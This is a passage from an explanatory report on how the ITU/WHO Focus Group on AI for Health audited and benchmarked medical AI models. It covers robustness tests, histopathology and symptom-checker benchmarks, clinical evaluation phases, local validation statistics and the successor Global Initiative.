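Hendrycks and Dietterich designed their disturbances for everyday photographs, and the developer pointed out that frost and fog do not occur in ophthalmology. Blur from a moving or badly focused camera and specks of dust, which some types of noise resemble, do occur. Leaving out frost and fog lowers the model's average score only from 0.63 to 0.61, so unrealistic tests do not explain its weakness. Oala and colleagues describe the model as highly robust to brightness changes and motion blur, although its error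 more than doubled under both.

Some of these errors may have been sensible refusals. Under heavy noise, the model often classified a photograph as too poor to grade, and the engineers counted this as a mistake. Counting refusals this way probably also explains why the error rate on clean photographs was 22% here but about 10% in the main test. A better test would count refusals separately, since in a clinic they would prompt staff to take another picture, which is close to the safe way of failing that the Focus Group's founders wanted.

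The paper also calls the leukaemia model robust to most disturbances, but its figures show an average error of more than 70% for ten of the 16. Changes in brightness, which the model's developers considered a realistic disturbance, cut the number of correct answers from 53 to 8 out of 73 images. For the Alzheimer's model, the engineers had no access to the original scans, so they added noise to the brain volumes calculated from them, which does not reproduce the effect of a faulty scan.

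### Robustness and generalization

The audits did not test generalization, which is how well a model performs on patients, sites or devices that its training data did not cover. A robustness test artificially changes the existing test images but keeps the same patients and diagnoses, so the engineers know what caused any drop in performance. A generalization test needs new patients from other places, with new ground truth. Many things change at once, including the cameras, the staff, the population and the severity of the disease. This makes a failure harder to explain, but the test is closer to what happens when a hospital buys the model.

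A model can pass a robustness test and fail a generalization test. The retinopathy data came from Chennai, and the model had seen only images from Indian-made cameras. It might cope with blurred photographs from those cameras but fail on sharp ones from another manufacturer's camera. The comparison between ADNI and EDSD did not test generalization either, because the model used there had trained on both datasets. The engineers could have tested generalization by training the model on one dataset and testing it on the other.

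Such a test also requires records of where each image came from. Oala, Murchison and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Health*, report that auditors often lack information about the measuring device and its settings. They recommend recording this information routinely when the data are collected. In the retinopathy audit, the engineers had to ask the developer to start recording the type of camera at each site.

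The engineers also could not check the quality of the original data because they did not have the raw images. They did not measure clinical benefit, which requires studies with patients.

### DEL7.3 and the second round of audits

The first audits followed methods from DEL7.3, which was then a reference work on bias, interpretability and robustness. By February 2022 its editors had turned it into a plan for a second round of audits. ITU's *DEL7.3 Update* (2022) lists ten topic groups, including those for malaria, dentistry and symptom assessment, plus a subgroup of the radiology group. Each would get an audit team of eight people, two each from AI technology, medicine, regulation and ethics, or a team of four if too few people volunteered.

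This exercise was broader than the first round. The teams would examine the whole life of a model, from data collection to maintenance, and could choose their own methods as long as they documented them. Each team was to write an audit report, a scientific paper and a program that could repeat the audit automatically. A review of all the reports would then help improve the common process. The aim at this stage was to find out which methods worked, although letting each team choose its own would have made the models' results hard to compare.

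The plan contains no results. At the Focus Group's last full meeting, in July 2023, the working group reported on a policy framework for the test platform but gave no findings from the second round. According to ITU's *Report of the 19th meeting (Meeting S) of the Focus Group* (2023), the evaluation programs for the topic groups were still to come. The 2020 audits of three models therefore remain the main evidence on how the group's measures work in practice.

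Archiving DEL7.3 left a gap in the approved framework, because DEL7.2 does not explain how to choose or define performance measures. ITU refers readers to DEL7.3 for that guidance.

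## The test platform, clinical evaluation and the successor initiative

The Focus Group needed software to run its benchmarks. A team called the Open Code Initiative worked on open-source building blocks for an assessment platform. Two grants from Fondation Botnar, a Swiss foundation, supported the platform and meetings with participants from low- and middle-income countries, according to ITU's final report.

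The developers based their demonstration platform on EvalAI, an open-source system for running AI competitions online. Organizers can use it to describe a task, score entries automatically and list the results on a leaderboard. They choose whether entrants upload a file of answers or a packaged model. Only the packaged model would meet DEL07's conditions, because entrants who compute the answers themselves must first receive the test cases.

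The software could not run a medical benchmark until a topic group supplied test data and a scoring program. The symptom assessment group had its first results on the platform by 2022, but programs for other topic groups were still to come when the Focus Group held its last full meeting in July 2023. It is unclear whether the platform ever hosted a public benchmark on undisclosed patient data.

### The 2019 histopathology run

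The Focus Group ran one early test on images of patients' tissue. Pathologists examine stained slices of breast tumours under a microscope and estimate by eye how many lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, have entered the tumour. The number helps predict how the disease will develop and whether treatment will work. The topic group on histopathology wanted to benchmark models that count these cells more precisely. Such models must also recognize cancer cells, which vary widely in shape.

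The topic group's working document, ITU's *Att.1* (2022), describes a collection of 90 images, divided into about 258,000 small patches. The group planned to withhold 80 images and publish the other ten. Developers could use the public images to check the staining and image quality, but ten would be too few to train a model from scratch. ITU staff would run each submitted model on the withheld images and publish its scores.

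On 28 May 2019 the group tested a model for detecting breast cancer cells, submitted by Alexander Binder, a researcher in Singapore. The organizers reported by email that its sensitivity was 91% and its specificity 88%. Fraunhofer HHI's *First proof-of-concept benchmarking run presented in ITU/WHO Focus Group* (2019) lists the run among the highlights of the group's meeting in Geneva that week.

The run was a useful rehearsal, but it is weak evidence of the model's quality. There was only one entry, and ITU does not specify whether the test used the withheld images. The 258,000 patches also carry less information than their number suggests. Each image supplied about 2,900 patches with the same staining, so a problem with one image could affect thousands of patches. Binder also had a connection to the topic group. Binder and its leader, Frederick Klauschen, published a paper together in 2020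 on deep learning for this kind of image.

For a larger benchmark, the topic group wanted pathologists in several countries to annotate a data set due for publication with that paper. Publication would have let developers obtain the images, even if the new annotations stayed secret. The group had not settled how many pathologists must agree before an annotation counts as ground truth. It wanted to report how many images a model classified with at least 95% or 99% accuracy, since a good average can hide a few images on which the model fails completely. In September 2022 the group resubmitted the document it had presented seven meetings earlier.

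### The symptom-assessment benchmark

The topic group on symptom assessment documented how it built a benchmark much more fully. A symptom-checking app asks users about their complaints, then suggests possible illnesses and how soon to see a doctor. The group's working document, also titled *Att.1* (ITU, 2022), lists contributors from competing companies such as Ada Health, Healthily, Babylon Health, Infermedica, Isabel Healthcare and Baidu, and from smaller firms in Tanzania and Colombia.

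These competitors began with a prototype called "Minimal Minimal Viable Benchmarking". For the first version, the group generated synthetic cases from a model of symptoms and illnesses known as the London Model. Synthetic cases suited the group's choice to test over an interface, which requires new cases for every run, because a computer can produce as many as the organizers want.

But a score on such cases mainly measures how closely an app's answers match the model that generated the cases. If that model made appendicitis too common, an app that diagnosed appendicitis too often would gain points.

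The group also had doctors write case vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented patients. These can be more realistic, but doctors' time costs money, and by the Brasília meeting the group was considering how to pay for it. Vignettes also lack an independent ground truth, because the doctor who invents the patient decides the correct diagnosis, and there is no biopsy or later hospital record to check it against.

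Much of the later work went into a shared encoding for symptoms. If a vignette describes sudden, severe pain in the lower right abdomen, one app might have a single entry for abdominal pain, while another stores its location, severity and onset separately. The second app loses information it could have used if the benchmark sends only "abdominal pain", but if the benchmark sends every detail, someone has to decide how the first app should handle details it can't record. A poor translation could lower an app's score even if its medical reasoning were sound.

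The group turned to SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary that gives each clinical term a code and arranges the terms from general to specific. It first matched the doctors' phrases to codes without attributes, then built an editor for adding details such as the severity, course and location of abdominal pain. Because two doctors could still choose different codes for the same complaint, the group extended its search tool to show how often a term had appeared in earlier cases and whether it was suitable for vignettes.

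The apps' answers also need a common format. Companies use their own levels of urgency, and these may not match one another or those of the Manchester Triage System, which emergency departments use to sort patients. Before comparing two apps, the organizers have to decide whether one company's "see a doctor soon" means the same as another's "within 24 hours".

By the Berlin meeting in 2022, the group had its first results on the Focus Group's audit platform, so it had at least connected a benchmark to the shared software. The prototypes covered only self-assessment by patients, although the group had also planned a benchmark for clinicians' tools. Even a complete set of scores would not have shown which app was safest for real patients, because the test cases were invented.

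### Clinical evaluation after the benchmark

The Focus Group's guidance on the next stage, clinical evaluation, was more complete. *Clinical evaluation of AI for health* (DEL7.4), which ITU published in 2023, divides evaluation into four phases. The first examines the model's purpose and suitability, and the second tests the model on a computer with independent external data. The third is a clinical study, and the fourth continues the evaluation after deployment. All four phases include ethical and economic evaluation. One of the three co-chairs who led the writing worked for Ada Health.

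A clinical study must compare the AI system with the care patients would otherwise receive and measure an outcome that matters to them. The study's organizers must also describe how they reduced bias, for example by assigning patients to groups at random.

The retina example shows why the comparator and the endpoint matter. Suppose 100 people with diabetic retinopathy use a screening service in which the model finds 90 of them, but only 60% of those 90 attend the follow-up appointment, so 54 people get treatment. Now suppose an existing service with human graders finds 80 of the 100 but books their appointments on the spot, and 90% attend, so 72 get treatment. The service with the model has higher sensitivity but gets fewer people into treatment. If the researchers had compared the model with no screening, they would have counted the 54 extra treatments as a success.

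A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this difference was not statistically significant. A benchmark on stored images could not have measured this difference, because it depends on how radiologists respond to the AI and on what happens to the women afterwards.

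ITU requires continued monitoring of safety and effectiveness after deployment, including unanticipated effects. It also calls for algorithmic audits. Unlike the 2020 trial audits, which examined models in general, these investigate how a particular error or harm came about. For example, if a clinic noticed that the retina model had missed several patients, the auditors might trace the errors to a new camera, then check whether other clinics had bought the same one.

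### The case for repeated local testing

Good results from a benchmark and a trial may not hold in other hospitals, because patients, scanners and working habits differ between hospitals and change over time within each one. Youssef and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 that one external test cannot show that a model will work in a given hospital, so each site should test it repeatedly.

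The Focus Group's framework addresses this objection with test data from several sites and monitoring after deployment. Data from many sites make a benchmark fairer and can reveal when a model works at only one hospital, but they cannot remove the differences between hospitals.

Suppose that a model's average sensitivity across hospitals is 90%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between them. If every hospital has plenty of cases, a benchmark at ten hospitals would measure the average with a standard error of

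5 ÷ √10 ≈ 1.6 percentage points.

With 100 hospitals, the standard error would be only 0.5 points. But sensitivity at the next hospital would still typically differ from the average by about 5 points, no matter how many others had taken part. Zenk and colleagues' brain tumour competition showed this kind of variation between hospitals.

Local testing has its own sample-size problem. A clinic that sees 20 diseased eyes a year would measure a sensitivity of 90% with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.067, or almost 7 points, so a real drop to 80% could be mistaken for chance variation. The clinic would also have to pay specialists to establish the ground truth, including for patients the model had cleared, in order to find the cases it missed. Such testing is especially hard for small hospitals and poor health systems.

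Youssef and colleagues are right about what a hospital needs to know, but a central benchmark is still useful because it can screen out weak models before hundreds of hospitals spend money on testing them. Its larger samples can also reveal problems too rare for one clinic to notice. Of the framework's parts, monitoring comes closest to repeated local testing, provided that hospitals check a sample drawn from all the model's answers against ground truth instead of waiting for complaints.

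### The Global Initiative on AI for Health

The successor organization has a wider purpose than the Focus Group. WHO's *Global Initiative on AI for Health* describes a long-term institution meant to "enable, facilitate, and implement AI in healthcare", with work on governance, policies and technical standards. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* adds the goal of finding sustainable ways to run AI programmes in individual countries. Nearly 400 people from 42 countries took part in the first meeting, in Riyadh in late 2023, according to ITU's *Preliminary Report of the 1st Workshop and Meeting*.

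In the foreword to its 2025 final report on the Focus Group, ITU presents the Open Code Initiative as an example of how open-source software can help put standards into practice. The Global Initiative kept the project and renamed it Open Code Infrastructure.

The initiative's working group on data is building on that software. In *Working Group*, Oala and Lecoultre set out a plan to describe medical data sets in a common format that machine-learning software can read, and to list them in a searchable catalogue. Later stages would add a secure protocol for exchanging data and models, then test it across several organizations. This could solve part of the Focus Group's problem, because benchmark organizers need to find suitable data and agree on the terms of access, but the protocol does not determine how to score a model.

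Funding is a serious obstacle. The participating organizations contribute staff time and other resources, but Oala and Lecoultre write that the later stages, including the exchange protocol and its test, depend on further funding. They ask for the equivalent of six and a half full-time staff and €100,000 a year for cloud computing.

Benchmarking was on the agenda again at the initiative's third meeting, which WHO's *Third meeting of the Global Initiative on AI for Health* (2026) announced for 16 to 18 September 2026 in Hangzhou, China. *Advancing AI for health* (2026), a WHO press release reproduced on WebWire, reports that more than 700 people from 41 countries attended. Health officials from ten countries named locally validated AI as one of their shared priorities.

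The working groups and topic groups set their own priorities for 2026 and 2027, including integrated guidance on evaluation, tools for regulators and a "benchmarking challenge" to explore how to test models on real patient data without moving sensitive information out of the participating institutions. This resembles the federated testing that DEL07 describes. WHO lists the challenge under local validation, so the initiative seems to be moving towards the kind of testing that Youssef and colleagues wanted. The release does not specify the medical task, the participating hospitals or the measures, and it gives no results.

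### Screening existing benchmarks

Another recent project, *InclusionMed* (2026), started with existing benchmarks. The InclusionMed Collaboration collected 388 candidates for testing medical AI and checked them against six criteria, including healthcare relevance, trustworthiness and whether others may use the material. The paper's main text does not present the project as part of the Global Initiative.

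One criterion covers timeliness and data independence. The reviewers looked for evidence that test questions had leaked into models' training data, and for safeguards against such leakage. They also checked whether the answers still matched current guidelines and whether the candidate benchmarks overlapped in their sources or content. An AI agent gathered the evidence and suggested assessments, and the researchers decided which benchmarks to keep.

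Eight candidate benchmarks passed this screening. The researchers then ran the same eight models on each of them. Three benchmarks had become too easy to be useful, and a fourth barely separated the models, which left four. Such checks depend on what a benchmark's creators publish, and only 104 of the 388 candidates had enough published material for others to reproduce them directly.

The Collaboration added its own private benchmark of 312 diagnostic cases. Keeping it private offers limited protection because the researchers adapted the cases from reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and a model may have been trained on the original reports, including the diagnoses. The researchers also sent the cases to the models over an interface, so under DEL07's rules they would need new cases for the next run.

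The final collection of five benchmarks has 1,034 tasks. The researchers could identify a country or region for 338 of them, and 318 of those were set in the United States. None of the benchmarks mainly tests how well AI helps patients and the public, the use that the Focus Group's symptom-assessment prototypes addressed.
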